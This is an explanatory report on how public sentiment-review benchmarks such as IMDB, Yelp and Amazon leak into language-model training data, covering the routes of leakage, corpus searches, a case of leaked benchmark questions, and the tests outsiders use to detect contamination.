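# Training-data contamination of public benchmarks and comparisons between language models and specialised models

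## What is being compared, and when is a benchmark contaminated?

A benchmark is a public dataset that researchers use to score and compare models. It is contaminated when its questions or answers are in the data that trained the model being tested. Contamination mainly affects large language models (LLMs), which are general text models that developers train on very large corpora and users direct with instructions. Much of the training text comes from the web, and so do many benchmarks. Researchers disagree about what counts as contamination. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of LLM theory, defines it as the accidental inclusion of test samples in a model's first training corpus, but adds that the problem is not limited to that stage. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) also covers later stages of training and use, and says the field lacks a unified definition.

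Contamination matters for a common kind of study, in which a research group runs an LLM and a specialised model (a model, usually smaller, trained on labelled examples of the one task it performs) on the same public dataset and reports which was more accurate. The dataset is often a collection of film, shop or restaurant reviews. For example, *Sentiment Analysis through LLM Negotiations* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the specialised model RoBERTa-Large with OpenAI's GPT-4. On IMDB film reviews, RoBERTa-Large got 95.9% right and GPT-4 88.5%; on Amazon reviews, the figures were 96.0% and 83.5%. These scores don't indicate how well current LLMs perform, but the study's design is typical.

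### The two contestants

The task in such studies is sentiment analysis, which *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes as determining whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. The review benchmarks leave out the neutral option. In the IMDB dataset, a copy of which is on the sharing site Hugging Face, one reviewer calls a film "one of the most amateurish and unbelievable bits of film" they had ever seen. Both kinds of model have to give this review the correct label, "negative".

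An LLM gets the review together with an instruction. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical one: "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" The model can write anything in reply, but the researcher needs a label. One method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two permitted answers and picks the more probable one. This can fail when the model spreads its probability over many wordings of the same answer, so Wei and colleagues add a list of the allowed answers to the prompt.

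The LLM gets its ability from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the largest part of that corpus came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that this part began as 45 terabytes of compressed text from 41 monthly snapshots, which filtering cut to 570 gigabytes. Nobody can read a corpus that large to check whether it contains a given film review.

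Every such corpus has a training cut-off, the date after which the developer collected no more text. The cut-off can be well before the model's release. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) list a cut-off of October 2019 for the original GPT-3, released in May 2020, and September 2021 for a version of GPT-3.5 released in March 2023. The three review datasets date from 2011 and 2015, so they had been public for years before either cut-off.

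The specialised model is typically a descendant of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Devlin and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first pretrain the model on unlabelled text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of a particular task and adjusting all of its parameters until its outputs fit the labels. Each task needs its own fine-tuned copy. A copy trained on labelled film reviews can only return "positive" or "negative". Fine-tuning usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, according to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3.

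The specialised model has therefore also been pretrained on general text. BERT was pretrained on books and English Wikipedia, and RoBERTa's developers added news and other web pages, as Dodge and colleagues recount. The test reviews may therefore be in the training data of either the specialised model or the language model.

The LLM is appealing because it seems to need no labelled reviews. Brown and colleagues call a test zero-shot when the prompt contains an instruction but no worked examples. In a few-shot test, the prompt also contains worked examples, typically 10 to 100 in their experiments, and the model's parameters do not change. The GPT-4 scores above are few-shot because, for each test review, Sun and colleagues looked up the most similar training reviews and put them in the prompt.

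### Why part of the data stays hidden

The makers of a dataset divide it into a training split, used to train models, and a test split, held back to evaluate them. A model can do well on its training examples by memorising details that don't help with new ones. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (Zhang and LeCun, 2015) reports that a small neural network predicted the exact star rating of 69.2% of the Amazon reviews it had trained on and 59.5% of those in the test split. Only the test figure estimates how well the network would do on reviews from outside the dataset.

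An LLM whose pretraining corpus contained the test split may have an advantage of the same sort. Inflation is the difference between a model's score on a test set it was exposed to and the score it would have had without the exposure:

inflation = score with exposure − score without exposure

Researchers can observe only the first term for a finished model. They would have to retrain the model on a cleaned corpus to measure the second term, or estimate it indirectly.

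### The three review datasets

Andrew Maas and five co-authors published the IMDB dataset in 2011. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page offers 25,000 "highly polar" reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, plus unlabelled ones. Each label is based on the reviewer's score out of ten. According to the README in Hugging Face's copy of the *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, a score of 4 or lower makes a review negative and 7 or higher makes it positive, while reviews with a 5 or a 6 appear only in the unlabelled part. The dataset includes at most 30 reviews per film. No film appears in both the training and test splits, so a model cannot do better on the test by learning which films in the training split attract bad reviews.

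Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) built the Yelp and Amazon datasets in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* because they wanted larger datasets than the field had. The Yelp reviews came from the company's 2015 data challenge, and the Amazon reviews came from the Stanford Network Analysis Project (SNAP). According to SNAP's *Web data* page, its collection of Amazon reviews covers 18 years up to March 2013. The researchers built two datasets from each source, one for predicting the exact number of stars and a "polarity" version with two labels. Comparisons of sentiment classifiers often use the polarity versions.

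| Dataset | Year | Training split | Test split | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2011 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1–4 of 10 | 7–10 of 10 |
| Yelp polarity | 2015 | 560,000 | 38,000 | 1–2 of 5 | 4–5 of 5 |
| Amazon polarity | 2015 | 3,600,000 | 400,000 | 1–2 of 5 | 4–5 of 5 |

The Yelp row departs from the original paper, in which Zhang and colleagues count 3 and 4 stars as positive. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, repeats that definition. It is almost certainly a slip, since it would discard every five-star review. *On the rate of convergence of a classifier based on a Transformer* (2021) counts 4 and 5 stars as positive, which is also the rule for Amazon.

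Zhang and LeCun left out three-star Amazon reviews because some are not clearly positive or negative, and because human raters in earlier studies agreed on the polarity of arbitrary texts only about 60% to 80% of the time. They also removed duplicates, kept only reviews of 100 to 1,014 characters, and drew equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, although 79% of reviews in the full collection had four or five stars. The benchmark is therefore easier and more balanced than the reviews a shop receives, and a score on it would imperfectly predict a model's accuracy on those reviews even if no model had seen the benchmark.

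In all three datasets, a fixed rule converts the reviewer's own rating into the label, without an annotator's judgment. The answer to a test question may therefore appear as a star rating beside the review on its original website.

### Three kinds of contamination

Suppose that the review of the "amateurish" film belongs to the test split, and that an LLM is about to label it.

If the LLM's training data contained the review's text but not its rating, the contamination is text-only. This would happen if a crawler saved the text of a web page but dropped the stars. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos et al., 2023) names IMDB among the datasets that such exposure may have compromised.

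Some researchers do not count training on test inputs alone as contamination. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, reserve the word for leaks that give a signal about the correct label. They class training on unlabelled test inputs as transductive learning, an established technique, though they grant that it probably improves performance. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, do count it as contamination, and found that it could raise the scores of small models. The choice of word matters little for a comparison between two models, which is uneven either way if only one of them was trained on the text of the test reviews.

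Text-and-label contamination means that the training data contained both the review and its correct answer. Whether a copy of the IMDB dataset causes this depends on its format. In the original release, each review is a separate file, and the answer is in the file's name and folder. For example, test/pos/200_8.txt is a positive test review with eight stars. A corpus that kept the files' contents but not their paths would contain only the text. The copy on Hugging Face is a table with the review in one column and "positive" or "negative" in the next, so a corpus that included the table would contain both.

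The researchers agree about exposure to the labelled test split. Sainz and colleagues hold that it completely invalidates an experiment, and Dodge and colleagues hold that it leaves no valid division between training and test data. Jiang and colleagues use a slightly narrower notion, "ground-truth contamination", in which the training data also include the wording of the test prompt.

Suppose instead that the review is in the training split, and that the LLM's corpus contained it with its label but contained no test reviews. This is task contamination, which means that labelled examples of the same task appear in the training data of a model that researchers later call zero-shot. The term comes from Li and Flanigan, who require labels because a text without one does not demonstrate the task. Palavalli and colleagues again prefer another name, "prior task understanding", but concede that it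 may break the zero-shot assumption.

Task contamination undermines fewer conclusions. Sainz and colleagues point out that a model that has seen the labelled training split can still be compared fairly with other models developed on that split, such as a specialised model fine-tuned on IMDB. But the claim that the LLM managed without labelled examples no longer holds.

Sainz and colleagues also warn about models trained on a dataset's annotation guidelines. This matters when the guidelines are long and full of examples. For the review datasets, the only guideline is a cut-off on a star scale, so there is little to leak.

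### When a "zero-shot" model is not zero-shot

The term "zero-shot" has two meanings that are often confused. Brown and colleagues use it when the prompt contains no worked examples, and they expressly leave open whether the model learns the task at test time or recognises it from training. Li and Flanigan use it only when the model has never seen examples of the task, including during training. An LLM trained on labelled reviews, but on none from the test set, can therefore meet the first definition and fail the second.

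This happens easily, because developers often follow pretraining with instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. Wei and colleagues tuned their model, FLAN, on more than 60 existing datasets, with up to 30,000 training examples from each. Holding out only the dataset under test would not have made its task new to the model. For example, a model tuned on labelled Yelp reviews has already been trained on thousands of examples of sentiment analysis before it is tested on IMDB. So they grouped the datasets by type of task, and counted a dataset as unseen only if the tuning had included nothing from its group.

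Few studies of a commercial LLM can apply that rule, since the developer chose the tuning data and may not publish them. Even small public tuning sets can include examples of a benchmark's task. Li and Flanigan searched the data used to tune Alpaca, an open model from 2023, and found eight examples of the task in SST-2, a benchmark of labelled film-review snippets. Pretraining poses the same problem on a larger scale, since any web page that shows a review with its star rating is a worked example of sentiment analysis. Under the strict definition, probably no LLM trained on the open web is zero-shot at this task.

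### The question behind the comparison

A company that wants to sort its customers' reviews needs to know which model will do better on reviews not yet written. A benchmark score on film reviews from 2011 is useful to it only as a forecast, and the kinds of contamination make that forecast less reliable to different degrees. Remembering the answer to a test review doesn't help with a new one, so text-and-label contamination can make the forecast wrong. A skill that the LLM learned from labelled training reviews does carry over, at least to similar reviews, so task contamination may leave the forecast roughly right while making the LLM look better than it is at learning without labels. The effect of text-only contamination is harder to judge, because familiarity with the test reviews may or may not help with other reviews.

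The closest substitute for unwritten reviews is post-cutoff data, meaning test data written after the training cut-off of every model in the comparison. If researchers have to use older reviews, they can aim for a matched comparison, in which the models' exposure to the task and its data is either the same or measured. A comparison between a BERT model fine-tuned on 25,000 labelled IMDB reviews and an LLM whose exposure is unknown does not meet that condition.

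## How do IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews get into a language model's training data?

The reviews in these datasets were on public websites before researchers collected them, and the datasets have been online since. A developer who gathers text from the web can therefore pick up a test review from the original page or from a copy of the benchmark. Developers also add labelled reviews on purpose, to teach a model the task. Researchers who test a chatbot on a benchmark may also be sending the benchmark's reviews to the company that trains the chatbot.

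### Review pages in web crawls

Developers who build a corpus from Common Crawl extract the text from its saved pages and filter it. These steps determine whether a star rating remains next to its review.

The filters applied to a web corpus can affect whether a review keeps its rating. Google built the C4 corpus from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot to train its T5 model. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* reports that C4's filters dropped every line that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. They also dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences or contained any word from a list of obscenities. A line reading "8/10" fails both line tests, so C4 would tend to keep a review's text but lose its rating, making the contamination text-only. A corpus with looser filters could keep both the text and the label from the same page. None of the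 corpus searches described below measured how often that happens.

The age of the reviews does little to keep them out of training data. Dodge and colleagues looked up a million of C4's web addresses in the Internet Archive, which records when it first saved a page. They estimate that 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, and that a smaller but not negligible share was 10 to 20 years old when Common Crawl saved it. The IMDB reviews, all from 2011 or earlier, could easily be among those older pages.

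### Copies of the datasets

Researchers repost benchmarks for convenience, often on Hugging Face or GitHub. A copy usually keeps the reviews and their labels together, so it can contaminate training data more seriously than the original web page.

Dodge and colleagues looked for this kind of leak in GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language benchmarks. They found many of the test files on GitHub, including one for the film-review snippets of SST-2. They then searched the unfiltered Common Crawl snapshot from 2019 for phrases from those files and read the matching pages. None of the pages was a copy of a dataset, and they concluded that the labelled test sets had not entered the crawl. However, they searched only one snapshot and only for selected phrases, and neither collection includes IMDB, Amazon or Yelp reviews.

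Corpora that take in code repositories directly are more exposed to contamination. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) searched four open corpora for the test sets of 82 datasets. One dataset was COPA, a small test of causal reasoning whose test file Dodge and colleagues had seen on GitHub. C4 contained 0.6% of COPA's test questions. RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama model that includes files from GitHub, contained all of them, most likely because the test file had been copied into it.

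File size partly determines whether the same could happen to IMDB. The Stack, a large corpus of code, excludes files of more than one megabyte, according to Elazar and colleagues. This would rule out a single table of 25,000 IMDB test reviews, which is far larger. The original release stores each review in a separate small file, so the reviews would pass such a filter, though perhaps without their labels.

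### Labelled reviews added on purpose

The best-documented route is instruction tuning, because developers of open models publish lists of the datasets they used. FLAN, a collection Wei and colleagues assembled in 2021, includes four sentiment datasets: IMDB, Yelp, SST-2 and Sentiment140, a set of tweets. Wei and colleagues held these out when they tested their own model on sentiment analysis, but developers who tune a model for general use have no reason to do so. Google trained its Flan-T5 models, released in 2022, on the sentiment datasets along with the rest.

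The research collaboration BigScience released T0 in 2021 after training it on the IMDB, Amazon polarity and five-star Yelp datasets, as well as film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and a set of app reviews. The data came from the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), for which volunteers wrote templates that turn rows of existing datasets into instructions. A template for IMDB might add a question after the review and give the label as the answer, which produces a worked example of the exact task that researchers later set the model.

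Both projects trained on the datasets' training splits, which is task contamination. T0 may never have been trained on an IMDB test review, but it learned from labelled IMDB reviews, much as a fine-tuned BERT does.

Developers now also include instruction-format data in pretraining. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, an open model from a German consortium, which received such data "already at the pretraining stage". The paper also mentions a component called "Dolmino Flan" in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The name suggests a link to FLAN but doesn't establish that the component still contains the IMDB and Yelp tasks. Researchers sometimes choose a "base" model, one without instruction tuning, in the hope of a cleaner test, but with recent models this no longer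 rules out training on labelled reviews.

### Reviews that researchers send to a provider

A company can also acquire test data from its users. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) reviewed 212 papers from late November 2022 to early October 2023 that ran OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 90 of them, the researchers used ChatGPT's web interface, under a policy that allowed OpenAI to train on what users typed. Users could opt out, but Balloccu and colleagues found no sign that any of these researchers had. From March 2023 the policy exempted text sent through the API (the interface for programmers), and use of the web interface fell quickly after that.

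In the 90 papers, researchers sent OpenAI about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets, 26 of them for sentiment analysis. For eight of those 26, they sent more than 95% of the data, and for another eight, less than 5%. The total may be too high, because Balloccu and colleagues assumed that researchers had used the whole dataset unless their paper mentioned a sample. The total also leaves out unpublished experiments and anything sent through the API before March 2023.

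These figures cover items that OpenAI could have trained on, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did. If it did, the data would have been unusually useful, since each item came with an instruction explaining the task. Some researchers also sent the correct labels, for example in few-shot prompts.

A provider would have trouble finding such items to remove them. Balloccu and colleagues point out that users add instructions around a test item, shorten it, or deliberately alter it to see whether the model can still handle it. The text then no longer matches the benchmark, which makes every kind of corpus search harder.

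### How a search decides that a review is in the corpus

Most searches look for shared runs of text. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Take a test review that reads "The plot drags but the two leads are a joy to watch." It has twelve words and therefore eight overlapping runs of five words, from "the plot drags but the" to "are a joy to watch". A program looks up each run in the corpus and counts how many it finds. Suppose that the corpus contains one of the following texts, and that the program ignores capitals and punctuation:

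| Text in the corpus | Five-word runs found |
|---|---|
| The plot drags but the two leads are a joy to watch. | 8 of 8 |
| The plot drags, but both leads are a joy to watch. | 2 of 8 |
| A slow story, saved by a pair of delightful stars. | 0 of 8 |

Replacing "the two" with "both" eliminates six of the eight matching runs, because any run that includes either of the replaced words no longer matches. The paraphrase in the last row shares no run with the test review, but it expresses the same opinion, and a model might still learn something about the review from it.

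The researcher has to choose the length of the run and the share that counts as a match. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) lists the common choices. OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4, while Elazar and colleagues required the full text to match. Long runs rarely match by accident, but they miss more altered copies and can't be used on texts shorter than the run. A 13-word run, for example, can't be used on the twelve-word review above.

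Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, take every 50-character stretch of a test item, moving forward one word at a time, and compute

η = stretches found in the corpus ÷ all stretches in the item

An item counts as "clean" if η is below 20%, "dirty" if it is 80% or more, and "suspicious" in between. This rule can still catch a long review with a few changes, because the unchanged stretches match. But the search is sensitive to capitals and punctuation, so it could miss a copy in lower case.

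Formatting differences make the review datasets particularly hard to match with crawled pages. The IMDB files still contain the HTML tags that marked line breaks on the website, and the Amazon and Yelp files represent a line break as a backslash followed by the letter n. A crawler's text extractor normally turns these breaks into blank space. Any run of words that spans a break then differs between the dataset and the crawled page, so a search for the full text of a review containing a break would miss it.

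Short texts can cause false matches. One of the benchmarks that Xu and colleagues checked contains the question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which matched unrelated dialogue. When they had a language model sort the flagged items, such false matches made up between 1% and about 3% of the total, depending on the corpus.

### What the searches found

A program cannot reread terabytes of text for every phrase in every test item, so researchers build an index first. The original infini-gram, from 2024, uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that begins there. A program can find any phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search. But the index takes up about six times as much space as the text. Its successor, infini-gram mini, stores only every 32nd entry, plus a compressed and rearranged copy of the text from which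 it can work out the missing entries. Its index is 44% of the size of the text. Xu and colleagues used it to index 46 terabytes, including the Pile (a corpus from 2020), the much larger DCLM-baseline, and three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025.

The results for review data are sparse:

| Search | Corpus | Review data checked | Test items found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and colleagues | C4 | SST-2 | 11.0% |
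| Elazar and colleagues | C4 | Amazon Reviews Multi | 2.28% |
| | OSCAR | Amazon Reviews Multi | 2.10% |
| | RedPajama | Amazon Reviews Multi | 2.06% |
| | The Pile | Amazon Reviews Multi | 1.48% |
| Xu and colleagues | The Pile, DCLM-baseline, 2025 crawls | None | No figure |

None of the three searches gives a figure for IMDB, Amazon polarity or Yelp. SST-2 consists of short snippets, which turn up in a web crawl more easily than full reviews do. Amazon Reviews Multi is a multilingual collection from 2020, separate from Amazon polarity. Roughly one in fifty of its reviews appeared in web corpora, which shows that Amazon reviews do reach them, but that rate can't be applied to the older dataset. Neither search checked whether the labels were there too.

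The gap is partly deliberate. Elazar and colleagues considered only datasets with at least two pieces of text per item, such as a passage and a question, and required these to appear in the same document. They excluded single-text tasks, giving sentiment analysis as an example, because such a text can occur on the web independently of the benchmark. That is a good reason when tracing copies of a benchmark, but the source of the text matters less when comparing models, because a model trained on the original IMDB page has also seen the test review.

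Results for other benchmarks suggest that a benchmark's contamination rate in one corpus is a poor guide to its rate in another. Xu and colleagues rated 40.1% of the items they sampled from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test based on Wikipedia, as dirty in DCLM-baseline. The figure was 2.7% in the first Common Crawl snapshot of 2025 and 33.0% in the next. When they found a question, they usually found its answer too, and 82.6% of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format. These were mostly exam-style questions, which people often repost with an answer key, so the proportion may be different for reviews. Anyone can submit a benchmark to Xu and colleagues' system, so somebody could obtain the missing figures for IMDB, Amazon and Yelp fairly easily.

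The choice of matching rule can also reverse a finding. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) reports that the Pile is substantially contaminated with HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and HumanEval, a test of programming. Xu and colleagues searched the same corpus and rated 0% of both benchmarks as dirty. Their rule counts an item as dirty only if at least 80% of its stretches of text match exactly, whereas the 2024 study compared several measures and thresholds and used the one judged best. The 0% result therefore means that the corpus contains no near-verbatim copies, but it may still contain altered ones.

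### A paraphrased benchmark in an open model

Soofi S is a model trained partly on altered copies of benchmark data. To train it on standard tasks, its developers built a dataset called QA-base by paraphrasing the training splits of 25 benchmarks in English and German. QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data for the annealing stage, the late part of pretraining in which developers concentrate their best material.

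One of the benchmarks was GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Its only split is meant for evaluation but carries Hugging Face's default label, "train". The software that assembled QA-base selected splits by name, so it took the test questions, and the model trained on paraphrases of them in English and in machine-translated German.

Droste and colleagues tracked the model's benchmark scores throughout the annealing stage. The score on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA questions, rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, with no jump when the leaked questions entered the training data. Scores on benchmarks that had not leaked also rose, by 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so the rise on GPQA looked like ordinary progress. Some of it may have been ordinary progress, but Droste and colleagues did not measure how much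 of the 11.1-point rise came from the leak.

People outside the project found the problem by reading QA-base, which the developers had published. Droste and colleagues confirmed it and found that the same mistake had let in three more benchmarks, none of which they had used to evaluate the model. They withdrew the GPQA scores, recalculated without them the average of every model in their comparison, and released a corrected dataset. Their software now checks each split against a list based on the benchmark's original publication.

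They will also screen future training data for n-gram overlap with their test sets, though the check on the splits is the more relevant fix. The screening should catch verbatim copies, but it would probably have missed many of the paraphrased GPQA questions and nearly all of the German ones.

The IMDB, Amazon and Yelp datasets have properly named test splits, so this mistake would not have leaked them. But a developer who used the method behind QA-base to paraphrase the IMDB training split would produce labelled reviews that a search for the original wording would not find. Only the developer's documentation could show that the training data contains them.

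### What is known about closed models

Anyone can look up the IMDB reviews in T0's training data, but the evidence is indirect for GPT-4 and any other model whose developer keeps the data private. OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for 50-character matches, but outsiders cannot repeat the search or try a different matching rule.

The CONDA report, which compiles 566 findings on contamination from 23 contributors, reflects this difference. It lists IMDB and the five-star Yelp dataset as contaminated for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but lists neither for any of the open corpora. The open corpora may still contain them, because the searches behind the open-corpus entries did not cover these two datasets. The entries for OpenAI's models appear to come from tests that prompt a model and examine its answers for signs of exposure, and the report warns that findings from such different methods are hardly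 comparable.

Even so, closed models were very likely trained on some of these reviews. Their developers train on web crawls, the reviews have been online for more than a decade, and instruction collections that contain them are free to download. But the evidence from open corpora does not show how much of a test split a closed model was trained on, or whether its training data included the labels.

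## Can outsiders tell whether a model has seen a test set?

Researchers who cannot search a model's training data have to test the model itself. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination and found that none of the developers of the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 had disclosed their training data.

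Some tests for contamination need only the model's written answers, while others need its token probabilities. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and an LLM works by giving every possible next token a probability. Anyone can read these probabilities from a model they can download, but companies with closed models usually reveal few or none.

### Asking the model to finish a review

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, check whether a model can recite a dataset. Their method, guided completion, works like this for IMDB:

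1. The prompt names the dataset and the split, gives a review's label and opening sentences, and tells the model to finish the review exactly as it appears in the dataset.
2. GPT-4, which has a few human-judged examples to go by, compares the continuation with the real ending and calls it an exact match, a near-exact match or neither.
3. The researchers repeat this for ten random reviews from the split. One exact match or two near-exact matches are enough to flag the whole split.

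They ran the test on the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using two splits from each of seven datasets, including IMDB and the five-star version of Yelp. The test flagged GPT-4 for the IMDB training split because the model reproduced the ending of at least one review. It did not flag GPT-4 for the IMDB test split or either Yelp split, and it did not flag GPT-3.5 for any of these four splits.

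To check the threshold, Golchin and Surdeanu fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets that it had previously failed to recite. Afterwards it produced at least one exact match from each. They also compared the method's verdicts with those of two human experts who read the same completions and applied the same rule. The verdicts agreed on all 14 splits for GPT-4 and on 13 of 14 for GPT-3.5. These figures show that GPT-4 is good at spotting a match, but not how often the method misses a split that was in the training data.

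A sample of ten reviews per split could often miss reviews that the model has memorised. If GPT-4 could recite 5% of the IMDB test reviews, the chance that a random sample of ten contains none of them would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

The paper also tries a looser check, which compares the model's continuations with and without the dataset's name in the prompt. The check flags a split if the name brings the continuations significantly closer to the real endings. Naming the dataset raised GPT-4's average ROUGE-L score, a measure of shared wording, from 0.14 to 0.24 on IMDB training reviews and left it at 0.16 on test reviews. The check flagged GPT-3.5 on both Yelp splits, but the increases were small (0.13 to 0.16 and 0.11 to 0.14) and the human experts found no matches there. For GPT-3.5, the check agreed with the experts on only 7 of 14 splits.

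### Offering a choice of wordings

A model may recognise a review that it can't recite, or that its provider's copyright filters stop it from reciting. *Data Contamination Quiz*, a second paper by Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), therefore uses a multiple-choice test. GPT-4 writes three versions of each review by replacing some words with synonyms. The model under test sees these versions, the original and a "none of these" option, and must give the letter of the original. The quiz uses 100 items per split.

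LLMs tend to favour certain letters whatever the options contain, so the researchers first run a quiz with four rewritten versions and no original. On the training split of AG News, a set of news articles, GPT-4 chose A 29 times, "none of these" (E) 71 times, and B, C and D never. If the originals had been in position A, some of GPT-4's correct answers would have come from its bias towards A. The researchers therefore put the original in each position that the model picked less than a fifth of the time. GPT-4 found the original 88 times in position B, 80 in C and 75 in D. The researchers use the highest of these scores as the upper estimate of contamination.

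The lower estimate corrects for luck:

lower estimate = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c)

Here p is the share of originals the model found, and c is how often it chose the same position when no original was there. GPT-3.5 found 55 of 100 originals on the IMDB test split, so p is 0.55. The published lower estimate of 46.4% implies that c was 16%, since (0.55 − 0.16) ÷ 0.84 = 0.464.

| Model | IMDB test split: quiz | Yelp test split: quiz | Both splits: guided completion |
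|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46–55% | 12–13% | 0% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 4–14% | 15–16% | 0% |

The two methods give opposite results for GPT-4. Golchin and Surdeanu support the quiz with a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets published after the models' training cut-offs. The models then picked out 70% to 87% of the originals they had been fine-tuned on, but at most 5% of the other originals from the same datasets. This suggests that these two models could not identify an original just because it read better than the alternatives.

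The experiment did not include GPT-4, though, and GPT-4's scores most need a control. Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, point out that swapping in synonyms makes text less fluent and can alter names and numbers, which makes the original easier to identify. A stronger model would detect these changes more easily. GPT-4 had also written the alternatives. Its 82% on IMDB is therefore a reason to suspect contamination, but it can't be read as the share of test reviews in its training data.

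Neither method shows whether a model saw the labels, because the guided-completion prompt supplies the label and every option in the quiz has the same one. A positive result could mean that the model saw only the text or that it saw the text with its labels.

### Measuring how predictable a text is

Membership inference tries to decide whether a particular text was in the training data. Training raises the probabilities that a model gives to the texts it trains on, so the simplest version averages the log-probabilities of the text's tokens:

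score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the researcher concludes that the model has seen the text.

A simple or clichéd review gets a high score even if the model has never seen it. One common correction, Min-K%, averages over only the least probable tokens, such as the lowest 20%, on the theory that an unseen text contains some words to which the model assigns very low probability. Another, the zlib ratio, adjusts the score for how much a compression program can shrink the text.

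Researchers grade these methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. Several early results were well above that, but later studies traced much of the success to the choice of texts. Researchers had typically counted Wikipedia articles from before a model's cut-off as seen and later articles as unseen. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) found that on such data Min-K% was detecting differences between time periods rather than whether the model had seen a text.

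Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, demonstrated the problem with a classifier that checks only which words a text contains and never uses the LLM. It found strong differences between the "seen" and "unseen" texts in all six collections they examined, though a method with no access to the model should do no better than guessing. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) lists causes besides dates. A researcher who tries to recreate the original sampling may do it slightly differently, and two collections that look alike on average can still differ in their unusual texts.

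Membership inference on IMDB has the same problem. It requires reviews that the model has certainly not seen, and the obvious source is reviews written after the model's training cut-off. Those discuss newer films, so a program could separate them from the 2011 reviews by film title alone. The dataset's own training and test splits don't solve the problem, since both have been online equally long.

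When researchers remove such differences, most of the signal disappears. Fu and colleagues drew seen and unseen texts at random from the training and held-out parts of the same datasets. For pretraining data, the average AUC ranged from 49.0% to 53.3% across the datasets they highlight. For fine-tuning data, it ranged from 52.0% to 74.1%, and one method reached 99.4% on a medical dataset. When they took seen and unseen texts from different subject areas, the result depended mainly on which area's texts the model predicted better.

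*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons why these attacks fail on pretraining data. Developers usually train on enormous corpora for only about one pass, so a single text may leave little trace. Unseen texts also share many phrases with seen ones, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Film reviews seem especially prone to the second problem because they use many stock phrases.

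### Shuffling the test set

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, test whether a model assigns a higher probability to a dataset's items in their published order than in other orders, which requires no unseen texts. If the order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the dataset should not systematically favour the published one. A model trained on a copy of the file may do so because it may have learned which item follows which.

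The researchers cut the dataset into blocks of neighbouring items. For each block they compute

s = log-probability in the published order − average log-probability over many shuffles

and then use a t-test to check whether s is above zero on average. The resulting p-value is the probability of an average at least this high if the model had not seen the dataset. A researcher who flags only datasets with p below 0.05 will wrongly accuse a clean model about 5% of the time. None of the other tests described here comes with such a guarantee.

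Oren and colleagues measured how much exposure the test can detect by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on data that included ten small test sets, each appearing between 1 and 100 times. The test did not detect any of the three sets that appeared once. It detected every set that appeared ten or more times, with p-values of about 10⁻¹¹ or lower. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

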